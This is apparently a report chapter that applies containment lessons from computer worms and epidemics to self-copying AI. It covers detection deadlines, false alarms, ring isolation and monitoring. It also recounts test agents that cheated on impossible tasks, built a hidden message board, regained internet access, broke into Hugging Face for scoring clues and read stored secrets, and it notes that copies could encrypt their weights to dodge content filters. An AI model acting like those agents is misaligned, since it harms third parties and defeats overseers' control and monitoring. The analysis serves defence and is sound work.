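The main simulation had 360,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion possible addresses, and each infected machine tried ten addresses a second. About one attempt in 12,000 finds a vulnerable machine, so an infected machine takes about 20 minutes on average to infect another. If every network blocks each infected machine within 20 minutes of its infection, R stays below one, and the simulations gave the same limit. With a longer delay, the worm would eventually reach every vulnerable machine.

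Defenders who blocked the worm by content had about two hours to act if they were to keep infections below 1 per cent after a day. One description of the worm is enough to block every copy, including copies that nobody has found, whereas a list of addresses needs a new entry for each infected machine. With a worm ten times as fast, keeping infections below 10 per cent meant blocking by address within three minutes or by content within 18. Slammer's doubling time implies that each infected machine at first infected another about every 12 seconds, so blocking by address would have had to work within that time.

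All these limits assume that every network takes part. Moore and colleagues also tested cases where defenders had two hours and only some networks blocked by content. When three quarters of customer networks took part, the worm still infected more than a quarter of vulnerable machines in a day. When the 20 largest internet providers took part instead, it infected a minority, and with the 40 largest it infected less than 5 per cent. Large providers are more useful because they also carry traffic between other networks.

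Faster worms could spread through even small gaps in filtering. The 100 largest internet providers could filter 98.9 per cent of the routes between vulnerable machines. Even if they reacted in under a second, they couldn't reliably stop a worm that made 100 infection attempts a second from reaching 18 per cent of those machines.

The simulations leave out cleaning, because Moore and colleagues expected repairs to take at least a day. Without cleaning, the worm keeps spreading through any open route, so the results are too pessimistic for a slow replicator whose copies people are also removing. Blocking was meant to give people time to make repairs, which were slow after Code Red.

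### Machines that catch the worm again

Moore and colleagues checked 10,000 of the infected addresses every day after Code Red's first outbreak. In the last week of July 2001, the share of patched machines rose by about 1.5 per cent a day, despite heavy news coverage of the worm's expected return. The share doubled, from 32 to 64 per cent, only after the worm had returned. By mid-August, owners had patched 66 per cent of the machines in the United Kingdom but only 13 per cent of those in China.

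Many owners could remove Code Red by restarting the machine, because the worm existed only in working memory. But an unpatched machine could be reinfected as soon as it went back online, and some were infected while their owners were installing the patch.

In 2016 the Mirai worm took over several hundred thousand devices, mainly cameras, video recorders and home routers, by logging in with factory-set passwords. Its operators used the resulting botnet, a network of infected machines controlled remotely, to knock websites offline. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but the worm could soon infect it again. A device that restarts once a week and is reinfected an hour later is still infected more than 99 per cent of the time. To keep the worm out, the owner has to change the password, update the device or throw it away.

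Mirai's author published its source code in autumn 2016, and other people have built new botnets from it. Removing every copy of the original would not have prevented the new botnets, and published model weights pose the same problem.

### Conficker, from takeover to clean-up

Conficker is the best test of a long, organised response. It began to spread in November 2008 among Windows machines that lacked a patch Microsoft had released weeks earlier, according to the Conficker Working Group (2010). A second version, which could also spread on USB sticks, appeared in late December, and three more versions followed.

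Estimates of its size varied widely, but all were in the millions. Counting infected machines is difficult because many change their internet address when they reconnect. During two weeks in August 2001, for example, researchers saw two million addresses spreading Code Red, but never more than about 143,000 in any ten-minute period.

Conficker's creators wanted a botnet they could command through a channel that defenders couldn't easily shut off. Each infected machine used a formula to generate about 250 new domain names a day and tried to contact them. The creators only had to register one of those names to give orders. Analysts could also register the names and record which machines made contact, according to CAIDA, an internet research group in San Diego.

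Security companies, researchers and the organisations that manage domain names formed the Conficker Working Group to register or block the names before the worm's authors could use them. The authors then expanded the list, and a third version of the worm looked for names under 103 country domains, such as .in and .fr, according to the trade publication SecurityWeek. ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names worldwide, was a key member of the group but had no formal relationship with most of the organisations that run country domains. Local laws also sometimes made blocking difficult.

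The Conficker Working Group nevertheless kept the worm's creators from using the botnet. Nearly everyone interviewed for the group's report considered this part of the effort a success (Chapman, 2011, *Headless Conficker worm lives in computers*). The group thought its biggest failure was not cleaning the infected machines, according to iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures*. Millions were still infected when the report came out in January 2011. Members wished they had concentrated more on cleaning from the start and coordinated better with internet providers, according to Dark Reading's *Combating Conficker*.

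Six years after the group took over the control addresses, nearly a million machines still carried Conficker, although the attackers had abandoned it. Infections disappeared even more slowly than people replaced their Windows XP computers. Without a self-spreading repair worm or a court-ordered clean-up, somebody had to persuade each owner to act.

Several countries had set up national centres to help with the clean-up. Researchers who compared Conficker's growth, peak and decline across countries found that these centres had made no visible difference. Differences in technological development and in the use of unlicensed software explained much of the variation. This is strong evidence against relying on such centres to finish a clean-up, but weaker evidence about what they could do in an emergency, because Conficker was no longer under anyone's control and some internet providers may have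 seen little reason to trouble their customers about it. By contrast, owners of machines vulnerable to Code Red patched them much faster once the worm was spreading again.

### How far the lesson applies to AI

These outbreaks usually stopped growing early, often for reasons that had little to do with defenders, such as a lack of open hosts or a stop date in the program. They were rarely cleared completely. System administrators eradicated the Morris worm of 1988, but Code Red and Slammer persisted, according to a post in the network operators' discussion *Santa Fe city government computers knocked out by worm*. The Morris worm had infected only several thousand machines, on an internet small enough for administrators to deal with nearly all of them.

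AI copies that carry their own weights are too large to spread as fast as the fastest worms. Slammer needed one small packet, while the largest model in Air and colleagues' study, at 119 gigabytes, would take more than two and a half hours to send over a 100-megabit connection. Smaller models could still match Code Red's pace. The smaller model in the study's chain from Canada to India took about 54 minutes per copy. If every copy kept up that pace without failing, the population would double every 37 to 54 minutes. A model's size slows the copying but not the search for vulnerable machines, because an agent can search with small messages and send the weights once it has found one.

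The need for strong hardware helps defenders more. In the *Internet Quarantine* simulation, a tenth as many suitable hosts would give defenders 200 minutes to block an infected machine instead of 20. Owners of expensive hardware should also notice an intruder sooner. A 119-gigabyte model takes up most of the memory on two 80-gigabyte GPUs, so anyone who tries to use them will probably notice a problem, as Windows users did with the Jerusalem virus. Few people check what their TV box is computing, so copies that ran on household devices could go unnoticed and last as long as Mirai or Conficker.

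The record of earlier worms makes containment look too easy, because a rogue AI can adapt. Blocking by content works only if copies look alike. Moore and colleagues note that if every copy of a worm looked different, blocking by content would be no better than blocking by address. In their main simulation, that would cut the time available to respond from two hours to 20 minutes. A rogue AI's weights may stay the same, but a copy can encrypt them before sending them, so the copies may not look alike in transit. Brain and Stoned could not rewrite themselves when computers changed, and Conficker depended on its creators for new versions, but Guan and colleagues' worm sometimes changed its own code during the experiment. Cadotte warns that removal can also leave behind the variants best able to resist it, as antibiotics do with bacteria.

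The remaining copies of Conficker did little harm because the working group had cut them off from the people who could send them commands. The same approach could work against agents that rely on a company's model. But a copy that runs its own weights doesn't need commands, so a million leftover copies could go on doing whatever they were doing.

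## How soon must the copies be found?

Defenders cannot block traffic or clean machines until someone notices that something is spreading. They can be too late in two ways. Each copy may do most of its copying before anyone finds it, or there may be too many copies for defenders to remove.

### Spread before symptoms

Health authorities stopped SARS, a severe lung disease that spread internationally in 2003, largely by isolating patients and quarantining their contacts. In *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* (2004), Fraser, Riley and colleagues asked which other diseases the same measures could stop. Their answer depends on R0 and on θ (theta), the share of transmission that happens before an infected person has symptoms or that comes from people who never develop any.

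Suppose doctors isolate every patient perfectly as soon as symptoms appear. This prevents all later transmission but none of the earlier transmission, so each case still infects θ × R0 others. The outbreak shrinks only if that number is below one:

θ < 1/R0

If R0 is 2, up to half of transmission can happen before symptoms. If R0 is 5, the limit is a fifth. Better isolation can't get round this limit, because the formula already assumes that isolation is perfect. If isolation stops only a share ε of the transmission that would follow symptoms, the requirement becomes stricter:

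R0 × (1 − ε + εθ) < 1

SARS meets this condition fairly easily. Patients seem to have been most infectious five to ten days after they fell ill, and Fraser and colleagues put θ, the share of transmission that occurs before or without symptoms, below 11 per cent. R0 in Hong Kong was between 2 and 4. Even at 4, perfect isolation would leave each case infecting fewer than 0.44 others, and isolation that was 90 per cent effective would leave about 0.8. At 75 per cent, each case could infect as many as 1.3 others, enough for the epidemic to grow, so hospitals had some room for error but not much.

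Between 30 and 50 per cent of influenza transmission happens before symptoms. Even perfect isolation of people with symptoms therefore fails once R0 reaches 2 if the share is 50 per cent, or 3.3 if it is 30 per cent. People are infectious for only three or four days, so someone who feels ill at work and stays until the evening has used up much of the time in which isolation could help. In the model, a pandemic strain would be very hard to control even with 90 per cent effective quarantine and contact tracing. HIV spreads less readily than smallpox, but Fraser and colleagues rated it much harder to control because more than 80 per cent of its transmission comes before the symptoms of AIDS.

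### When a copy does its copying

For software, θ is the share of its copying that a copy does before defenders notice it. It should also include the copying done between notice and removal. Fraser and colleagues likewise treat delays between symptoms and isolation as an increase in θ, and SARS patients in Hong Kong often took two days or more to reach a hospital.

If R0 is 5 and a fifth of copies are never noticed, θ is at least 20 per cent, because those copies do all their copying unnoticed. Removing every other copy the moment it starts would then only hold the population steady.

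Two replicators with the same R0 can have very different values of θ. Suppose defenders find and remove every copy on its fourth day. The rent-paying copy described earlier can't afford any offspring before day five, so its θ is zero and the population dies out in one generation. A copy that breaks into two machines on its first day and then stops copying itself has a θ of 100 per cent, so removing it on day four doesn't slow the spread. Copies that spread by breaking into machines are probably closer to the second case, since Air and colleagues' agents took only 30 to 60 minutes to make a copy once they had a weak target.

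When copying is spread evenly over a copy's life, the criterion gives the same limit on survival as before, five days in the worked example.

During an outbreak, epidemiologists can estimate θ by tracing who infected whom and checking whether each source had symptoms at the time. Fraser and colleagues think the first few hundred cases would be enough. Investigators of a software outbreak could compare when each copy started with when somebody noticed its parent. Their estimate would probably be too low, because their records would be missing the copies that nobody noticed.

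### The deadline for the whole population

Growing from one copy to 10,000 takes a little over 13 doublings. That takes 40 days at three days per doubling, about the pace Zhou and Freeman expect on household devices, and 40 hours at three hours per doubling.

Whether 10,000 copies are too many depends on how fast defenders can remove them. A population that doubles every three days gains about 0.23 copies a day for each copy it has. A team that can remove 100 copies a day can shrink a population of up to about 430, but will fall behind a larger one. The table shows this limit for teams of different capacities, and how long a single copy takes, on average, to multiply to that number.

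| Copies the team can remove per day | Limit if copies double every 3 days | Limit if copies double every 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43 copies, after 16 days | 2 copies, after 3 hours |
| 100 | 430 copies, after 26 days | 18 copies, after 13 hours |
| 1,000 | 4,300 copies, after 36 days | 180 copies, after 22 hours |

A tenfold increase in removal capacity gives defenders ten more days against the slow population and ten more hours against the fast one. Any time they spend organising reduces the time they have to detect the outbreak. If it takes a week to assemble the team that removes 100 copies a day, defenders must learn of the slow outbreak by day 19, and they have no chance against the fast one. Because surviving lines of copies are larger than the average, the real deadlines are about one doubling time earlier if R is 2.

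A defender who can stop many copies with one decision is less constrained by these figures. A company that refuses service to every agent using its model doesn't have to remove them one by one. Similarly, defenders in the worm simulations had far more time to respond if they blocked the worm by its content than if they blocked it machine by machine.

Defenders also can't choose when they first notice an outbreak. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance per day of being noticed. By the first sighting, the slow population would have grown to 24 copies on average, which the team that removes 100 a day could handle. The fast population would have reached about 555, roughly 30 times as many fast-growing copies as that team could handle.

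Fast growth hurts defenders twice, because there are more copies when they first notice and they can keep up with fewer. They can expect to be in time only if:

removals per day × daily chance of noticing a copy > (daily growth rate)²

If the population grows 24 times as fast, the left-hand side must therefore be 576 times as large. Defenders could achieve that by removing 24 times as many copies per day and being 24 times as likely to notice each one. The formula's assumption that the first sighting leads them to all the other copies is optimistic, but they should notice later copies sooner once they know what to look for.

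### What defenders could watch

A self-copying AI leaves traces with several organisations, none of which sees everything.

| Signal | Who sees it | When it appears | Innocent causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network scanning, or trying many machines to see which respond | Administrators of the networks involved | Before a break-in | Security checks, research surveys |
| Payment for a new server | Hosting and card companies | Before a rented copy starts | New customers |
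| Large file transfer | Network operators, hosting companies | While the weights are moving | Backups, ordinary model downloads |
| Unexplained processor load | The machine's owner, the cloud provider | Once the new copy is running | Other AI work, video processing |
| Unusual requests to a hosted model | The company that provides the model | Throughout the copy's life | Other people's agents |

An earlier signal can keep θ lower. A copy's scanning for new hosts can reveal it before it has any offspring, whereas heavy processor load on a new host reveals the offspring, after the parent has already copied itself.

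For every signal, there is also a kind of replicator that doesn't produce it, even when it isn't trying to hide. An agent that is just 50 kilobytes of text makes no large transfer. A copy that runs its own weights sends no requests to a model provider, and one that rents servers doesn't need to scan for vulnerable machines. Defenders who watch only for break-ins would miss copies that rent servers, and a card company would miss almost all other copies.

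Reports from several of these organisations could reveal a copy that no single report would. AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, in July 2026. According to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, the early reconnaissance probes were each too minor to trigger an escalation. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company caught the intrusion by having language models sort through its security records and connecting the signals they picked out.

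### What false alarms cost

Real cases are rare at the start of an outbreak, so nearly all early alarms will be false, even with a good detector. Suppose 100 of a million machines are running copies, and each day a detector flags 95 per cent of those machines and 1 per cent of the clean ones. It raises 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so about one in 106 is real. If an analyst needs half an hour to check each alarm, checking a day's alarms takes about 5,000 hours, enough to occupy more than 600 full-time analysts.

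A team that could check only 1,000 alarms a day would have about a 9 per cent chance of finding a given copy each day. In the worked example, that would lower R from 2 to just above 1, so the population would still grow. The detector misses very few copies, but copies keep spreading while their alarms wait to be checked.

One remedy is to investigate only the machines that two such detectors both flag. If the detectors make their mistakes independently, the list will include about 90 of the 100 copies, along with 100 clean machines. Nearly half of the alarms are then real, and a team of a dozen analysts can check them all on the same day. If a copy missed one day can be caught the next, R in the worked example falls to about 0.2.

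Independence is a strong assumption, though. At a laboratory that trains AI models, training causes both large file transfers and heavy processor load, so a second detector would clear few of the machines that the first wrongly flagged. The two detectors would work much better together at an office that doesn't train models, such as an accountant's.

Waiting also makes alarms more reliable. If there were 10,000 copies instead of 100, about half of the single detector's alarms would be real. But a population that doubles every three days takes 20 days to grow that much, and by then it is far too large for a team that can remove 1,000 copies a day to contain.

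SANS recommends planting decoys, such as fake passwords and fake servers. Agents can't easily tell them from real ones. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to use a fake password, so an alarm from a decoy is much more likely to be real than other alarms. A decoy works only if a copy comes across it, so decoys are better suited to catching copies that search networks for passwords than copies that rent servers.

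False positives also add work during the clean-up. The agents that broke into Hugging Face left behind pieces of test code that responders couldn't tell from real rootkits, which are programs that keep an intruder hidden. According to SANS, the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies as a result.

### The Hugging Face incident

The agents responsible belonged to OpenAI, which was testing whether its models could turn known software flaws into working attacks. The agents were not self-copying. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them in batches, and what spread among them was information and participation in the attack. The incident therefore can't be used to estimate R or θ for self-copying AI, but it shows when a well-equipped company noticed that its agents were out of control.

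The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and some of those agents looked for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found an unsanctioned message board that one of them had set up inside a shared internal service. More than 50 were using it within a few hours of the first message. Between 8 and 13 July, the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the test would be scored.

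OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists several earlier warnings.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Response at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't learn how significant this was |
| 27 June | An alarm went off for network scanning | On-call staff traced it to the agents and let the test continue |
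| 5 July | An alarm followed the failure of an overloaded internal server | Staff found that agents had taken control of the server, and rebuilt it; testing resumed on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Agents regained internet access, set up a new board and broke into Hugging Face | None |
| 19 July | An alarm went off for unusual use of internal accounts | Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |

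The alarm that finally led to a shutdown came eleven and a half days after the agents regained internet access and eight days after they first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers. By then the agents had turned to OpenAI's own systems, so the alarm wasn't a response to the Hugging Face attack. In the hours between the alarm and the shutdown, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

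If they had been self-copying models that doubled every three days, one copy would have become about 14 in those eleven and a half days. If they had doubled every three hours, they would have had time to double 92 times, but they would have run out of hosts long before the alarm.

OpenAI had a better detector, AI monitors that read its models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that they were not running on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face and more than nine days before the alarm on 19 July. That estimate is for the system OpenAI had in late August, after it had studied the incident and tuned its retrospective monitoring to catch this kind of behaviour, so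 the monitors of early July might have done worse. The estimate also doesn't include how many false alarms the system would raise.

An earlier alarm might not have been enough. Staff had already looked into two alarms and connected the first to the message board, but testing went on. OpenAI's new rule gives people who receive one of the most severe alerts 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The company will sometimes interrupt harmless experiments this way, which is reasonable for a laboratory, but a hospital could hardly switch off its servers whenever staff couldn't rule out an alert within 30 minutes.

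Hugging Face seems to have noticed the attack much sooner. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, based on Wall Street Journal reporting, says the company ended the attack two days after detecting it. Since the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face probably detected it on the first day. But the agents took less than 13 hours to get from a single server process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines, so most of the damage could still have happened after detection.

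Part of the delay came when Hugging Face asked commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and they refused because the records contained real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, the open-weight model from Zhou and Freeman's self-copying test, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. It has since changed its alerts so that severe ones reach a responder within minutes, including at weekends, when this attack took place.

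Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing. In such cases the developer has advantages that it would lack in an outbreak of self-copying AI. OpenAI had launched the agents, could read their reasoning and could stop all of them centrally. If a copy runs its own weights on a stranger's computer, only the computer's owner could read its reasoning or stop it, and the owner may not know it is there.

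## Would clearing the machines around each known copy stop the spread?

By the time defenders find a copy, it may already have spread to other machines, most likely ones it could easily reach. In a ring strategy, responders treat, isolate or remove the hosts around a known case without waiting for evidence that each one is infected. Health authorities have used this strategy against smallpox and Ebola, and the British government used it against foot-and-mouth disease.

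### Smallpox

In 1964 a World Health Organization (WHO) committee called for vaccinating everybody in countries with smallpox. It had previously thought 80 per cent was enough, which agrees fairly well with the formula for the share of people a country needs to protect, 1 − 1/R0. *Smallpox Eradication* (Breman, 2021) puts the R0 of smallpox at three to six, which gives a share between 67 and 83 per cent.

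In practice, smallpox could break out even where vaccination was well above that level. *Mass Vaccination and Surveillance/Containment in the Eradication of Smallpox* (Lane, 2006) describes an outbreak of 33 cases in the Nigerian city of Abakaliki after a campaign had successfully vaccinated 88 per cent of the population. In Central Java, where vaccination had reached more than 95 per cent of 23 million people, there were over 1,700 cases in 1969, according to *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*. Nearly all were among the people the vaccinators had missed. These people probably had more contact with one another than the formula assumes, since it treats unprotected people as scattered evenly through the population.

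William Foege, who led the smallpox programme in eastern Nigeria, tried a different approach in December 1966, when most of its supplies had yet to arrive. According to *Western and Central Africa*, a chapter of the WHO's history of the campaign, his team vaccinated people in one affected village and along nearby roads, and an outbreak of 19 cases ended in four weeks. Missionaries with a radio network reported two more outbreaks, of 14 and five cases, and each ended within three weeks. By the end of June 1967 smallpox seemed to have stopped spreading in the region, although the programme had vaccinated only 750,000 of its 12 million people. The teams vaccinated some of these people in mass campaigns where smallpox persisted, rather than in rings around known cases.

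In 1968 Foege proposed that the whole West and Central African programme give priority to finding and containing outbreaks. Workers isolated each patient, traced the patient's contacts, vaccinated them and watched them for symptoms. They then vaccinated the contacts of those contacts, in case they had missed someone or a vaccination had failed. *Smallpox* describes how, in some places, they also hired a guard to keep the patient at home and vaccinated every village within five kilometres.

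All of this depended on searching for cases, because official reports in Nigeria covered only about 5 per cent of them. Teams went to markets and schools, showed people pictures of smallpox and asked who had seen it. In nine countries, such searches found 5 per cent of known cases in the first half of 1968 and 68 per cent in November. The region's last known case was in May 1970.

Ring vaccination can't be credited with all of the success, because mass vaccination continued and reached another 33 million people in 1969. The evidence from Sierra Leone is better, because seven of its 13 districts were free of smallpox before mass vaccination was due to begin. A simulation in *Logistics of community smallpox control through contact tracing and ring vaccination* also suggests that a few well-targeted vaccinations can prevent many deaths. In a community of 10,000 people, vaccinating 2 per cent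 a day (about 200 people) left 48 dead on average. Adding up to 20 ring vaccinations a day reduced the average to 20 deaths.

Smallpox suited the method unusually well. Patients had an obvious rash, weren't infectious before they fell ill, and mostly infected people who had spent a long time close to them. Vaccinating a contact within about three days of exposure could prevent the disease. Lane criticises a 2002 model that favoured mass vaccination for assuming that workers would find only half of all contacts, that patients would spread the disease before they had symptoms, and that some isolated patients would still infect others. Those assumptions could easily fit a self-copying AI, even though they don't fit smallpox.

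### Ebola

*Efficacy and effectiveness of an rVSV-vectored vaccine in preventing Ebola virus disease* (Henao-Restrepo, Camacho and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial of an Ebola vaccine, mainly in Guinea in 2015. Whenever a laboratory confirmed a case, a team listed a "ring" of the patient's contacts and their contacts, typically about 80 people. The researchers randomly assigned 51 rings to immediate vaccination and 47 to vaccination three weeks later. From the tenth day on, none of the 2,119 people vaccinated immediately developed Ebola, compared with 16 of the 3,096 eligible people in the delayed rings.

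Vaccination came too late for many people in the rings. In the first ten days there were 20 cases among eligible people in the immediate rings and 21 in the delayed ones, so the vaccine had made almost no difference by then. On average, teams set up an immediate ring 9.8 days after its first patient fell ill.

Protection was also much lower for a ring as a whole than for a vaccinated person. Only about two thirds of eligible people in the immediate rings received the vaccine, and cases among all members, vaccinated or not, were about 65 per cent lower than in the delayed rings. The trial was too small to measure this reduction precisely. Teams drew no ring around 281 of the 476 cases during the trial, mostly early on, while they were still in training.

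### Foot-and-mouth disease

Britain's response to foot-and-mouth disease in 2001 included killing animals on farms around infected ones. Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues (2009), in *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease*, count 2,026 infected farms over seven months and another 8,570 where officials killed animals pre-emptively. These other farms had had contact with infected animals, bordered an infected farm, or lay within three kilometres of one. Kahn (2009), in *Modeling disease spread*, attributes nearly six million animal deaths to the policy. Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor (2006), in *Use and abuse of mathematical models*, put deaths from the epidemic and its control at about ten million. A separate cull of about 2.3 million animals for welfare reasons may explain some of the difference.

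Mathematical models strongly influenced the policy. Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London recommended slaughtering sick animals within 24 hours and then culling in a ring. The Scientist's *Mathematical predictions for foot and mouth disease* gives the distance as 1.5 kilometres. The official target became culling infected farms within 24 hours and their neighbours within 48. In another model, by Keeling and colleagues, the risk of infection fell with distance from an infected farm. *The performance of approximations of farm contiguity* reports that this model reproduced the regional pattern well. Its simulations matched only about 12 per cent of the individual farms that reported the disease, so it was a better guide to the course of the epidemic than to which farms to cull.

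Tildesley and colleagues later used an adapted version of the Keeling model to estimate what other policies would have done.

| Policy | Farms losing livestock (simulated average) | Duration in days |
|---|---|---|
| What happened in 2001 | 10,598 (actual) | 220 (actual) |
| No cull of neighbouring farms | 13,145 | 346 |
| Cull of the neighbours at lowest risk | 11,405 | 234 |
| Cull of all neighbours | 9,223 | 195 |
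| Cull of all neighbours, meeting the 24- and 48-hour targets | 7,468 | 181 |
| Cull of every farm within 0.8 km | 11,125 | 137 |

On these figures, the neighbour cull saved more farms than it culled, even though officials often chose small sheep farms at low risk. Tildesley and colleagues estimate that this poor targeting led to the loss of an extra 1,000 to 2,000 farms. The benefit also depended on where the outbreak started. For an outbreak starting in Cumbria, where livestock density is high, the cull reduced average losses from about 9,200 farms to 6,000. For one starting in Norfolk, it raised them from 28 to 29, because the outbreak would have died out anyway.

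Several veterinary researchers think the neighbour cull was unnecessary. *Destructive tension* (Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues, 2011) argues that slaughter on infected farms and a national ban on moving livestock had controlled the spread seven days before the neighbour cull began. It also reports that blood tests on sheep from the three-kilometre cull found infection in only one flock. In the experiments described in *Relationship between clinical signs and transmission of an infectious disease* (Charleston, Bankowski and colleagues, 2011), cattle were infectious for only 1.7 days on average, starting half a day after they showed signs. If farmers notice the signs quickly, the disease will have spread little by then, so culling a ring of neighbouring farms would catch few further infections.

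The simulations can't settle this dispute, because they rely on the kind of model that the critics reject. Even if we accept their results, they give a range of about 9,500 to 16,200 farms without a neighbour cull, which includes the actual total. The timing of the peak is stronger evidence that the cull didn't start the epidemic's decline, but it doesn't show how long the decline would have taken without the cull. Both sides favour finding and treating infected farms faster.

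### How complete a ring has to be

Call f the share of onward spread that lands on hosts inside a ring, and e the share of this that treatment stops. Treatment can close a host before a copy arrives, or end a new copy before it has offspring of its own. The population shrinks if:

R × (1 − f × e) < 1

To stop the spread, f × e must exceed 1 − 1/R, where f is the share of the spread inside the ring and e is the share of that spread the treatment stops. With an R of 3, f × e must be more than two thirds, so a ring that contains 80 per cent of the spread needs treatment that stops at least 83 per cent of it. The threshold is the same as for protecting hosts in advance, but defenders only have to treat hosts near known copies.

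| R | f × e must exceed | Treatment needed if the ring contains 90% of spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 37% |
| 2 | 50% | 56% |
| 3 | 67% | 74% |
| 5 | 80% | 89% |
| 10 | 90% | 100% |

Several small failures can add up to a large one. Suppose defenders find 90 per cent of copies, 90 per cent of those copies' offspring are inside the rings, defenders reach 90 per cent of these in time, and treatment works on 90 per cent of the ones they reach. Then f × e is only 66 per cent, and an R of 3 falls to 1.03, so the population would still grow, though slowly.

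Ebola in Guinea shows how much missing rings matter, because only 41 per cent of cases had one. If rings stopped 65 per cent of spread where they were used, that coverage would reduce R by about a quarter. This would stop an epidemic only if R were already below about 1.4. The epidemic in Guinea was already declining because of other measures.

Defenders have less time to respond to self-copying software than health workers had with smallpox. Smallpox takes 7 to 17 days to incubate, so workers usually had at least a week to find an infected contact before that person could infect anyone else. In Air and colleagues' chain from Canada to India, defenders would have had less than an hour to reach a new copy before it produced another.

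### Drawing the ring by links

That chain crossed four countries, so a ring drawn by physical distance would have been useless. Defenders need to draw the ring around the machines each known copy can reach, wherever they are.

| Link | Hosts in the ring | Quickest way to close the link |
|---|---|---|
| Shared credentials | Every machine that the same password or key opens | Cancel the password or key |
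| Network connections | Machines that the copy's host can contact | Block the connections |
| Common software flaw | Machines running the same vulnerable program | Switch off or patch the program |
| Shared account | Servers that the account has rented or could rent | Freeze the account |
| Common owner | Machines that the same people set up in the same way | Ask the owner to check them |

Suppose a company rents a cluster of 40 servers, and its staff find a copy on one of them. An administrator's key on that server opens the other 39, as well as six machines in the company's office and a backup server at another hosting company. The copy could also use the company's account to rent more servers.

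Suppose also that such a copy starts three others on average before anyone removes it. Of these, 1.8 are in the cluster, 0.6 are on the seven outside machines, 0.3 are on newly rented servers and 0.3 are on strangers' computers. If treatment stops 90 per cent of the spread inside the ring, the results are:

| Ring | Other machines treated | Spread inside the ring | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cluster | 39 | 60% | 1.38 |
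| Everything the key opens | 46 | 80% | 0.84 |
| The same, with a freeze on new rentals | 46 | 90% | 0.57 |

Treating the cluster perfectly would still leave R at 1.2, so the number of copies would keep growing. Treating the seven extra machines as well makes it decline. Shutting down other customers' servers in the same building would do a lot of harm and leave R unchanged, unless the copy could reach them.

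### Patching, isolating and wiping

Once defenders have drawn the ring, they have three main ways to treat the machines in it.

| | Patching | Isolating | Wiping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes if a patch exists, otherwise days or more | Seconds to minutes if defenders control the network | Hours or more, including rebuilding |
| Effect on a copy already there | Usually none | It keeps running but can't spread over the network | Ends it |
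| Harm to bystanders | Usually a short interruption | Services that need the network stop | All services stop, and recent data may be lost |
| Reversibility | Usually good | Very good | Poor without a clean backup |
| How spread can resume | Through another weakness | When someone reconnects the machine | Through the original flaw, if it is still open |

The smallpox vaccine could protect someone who had already caught the virus, but a patch can't remove a copy that is already running. Patching the machines around a known copy would therefore leave running any copies it had already made there, which are the reason for clearing those machines. Wiping the machines would remove these copies, but it is slow and destroys data on machines that may never have had one.

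Isolating the whole ring first makes sense because defenders can do it quickly and reverse it. In the example, the staff could cancel the key, freeze new rentals and disconnect the 47 machines, including the first server. They could then wipe the machines that show signs of a copy and patch all 47 before reconnecting them. Some copies may leave no signs, so the staff might also wipe machines that hold little data or are easy to rebuild.

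Isolating a machine is reversible, which is a large advantage over the culling policy of 2001. Tildesley and colleagues argue that culling too little is much riskier than culling too much, even though culling is irreversible. The case for acting early is stronger when most of the machines in a ring isolated by mistake can be back in service the same day.

### Observed contacts or every possible path?

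Smallpox workers mostly needed to know whom a patient had already met. Defenders could similarly use network records to find every machine that a copy's host had contacted. But the copy, or undiscovered copies it has made, might next spread through a connection that nobody has seen used.

In *Reachability, Not Observation*, Takashita (2026) examines how much defenders miss if they rely on the connections they observe. In one simulated network of 16,384 machines, each machine has only one open link at a time, and the links change in a 14-step cycle. An intruder that spreads along every open link reaches 99 per cent of the machines in 14 steps. It would need 11 steps if all the links were always open.

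Suppose defenders want to cut this network into two halves. No links cross between the halves at 13 of the 14 steps, so a single inspection would probably find nothing to block. At the remaining step, 8,192 links cross. When Takashita adds a set of permanent links, an inspection usually finds two that cross, but defenders would have to block 8,194 to separate the halves. Finding two may be more dangerous than finding none, because defenders may block those two and think they have finished.

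The chance of seeing a connection grows only in proportion to the time spent watching. If a backup server connects to an office network for one hour a day, defenders who look at a random moment have a 1 in 24 chance of seeing it, and those who watch for eight hours have about a 1 in 3 chance. An intruder that can choose when to cross would wait for a time they hadn't watched.

A single snapshot is much less misleading for the real internet than for the simulated network. Takashita compared snapshots of the links between the networks that make up the internet, and found that a defender relying on one snapshot would underestimate the number of links to block over the next two years by a factor of two at most. Between 2024 and 2026 the factor was about 1.5. Takashita didn't measure company or data-centre networks, which may change faster. A data centre that rotates its links by design could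 be closer to the simulated network.

Defenders can sometimes work out the paths a copy could take before they see it take them. Takashita planted eight security holes in a trading program. A tool that traced what each part could reach found all eight, while a search for forbidden commands found two. The equivalent in the rented cluster would be to list everything the administrator's key can open, whether or not anyone has used it there.

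However, a ring containing every reachable host could be enormous. If a copy exploits a flaw in a popular program, it could reach every computer that runs the program and accepts connections from the internet. Defenders should therefore use the paths a copy could take to decide which keys to cancel and which connections to block, since these measures cause little disruption. Wiping does more harm, so they should wipe a machine only when they have observed contact with a copy or found other evidence of one.

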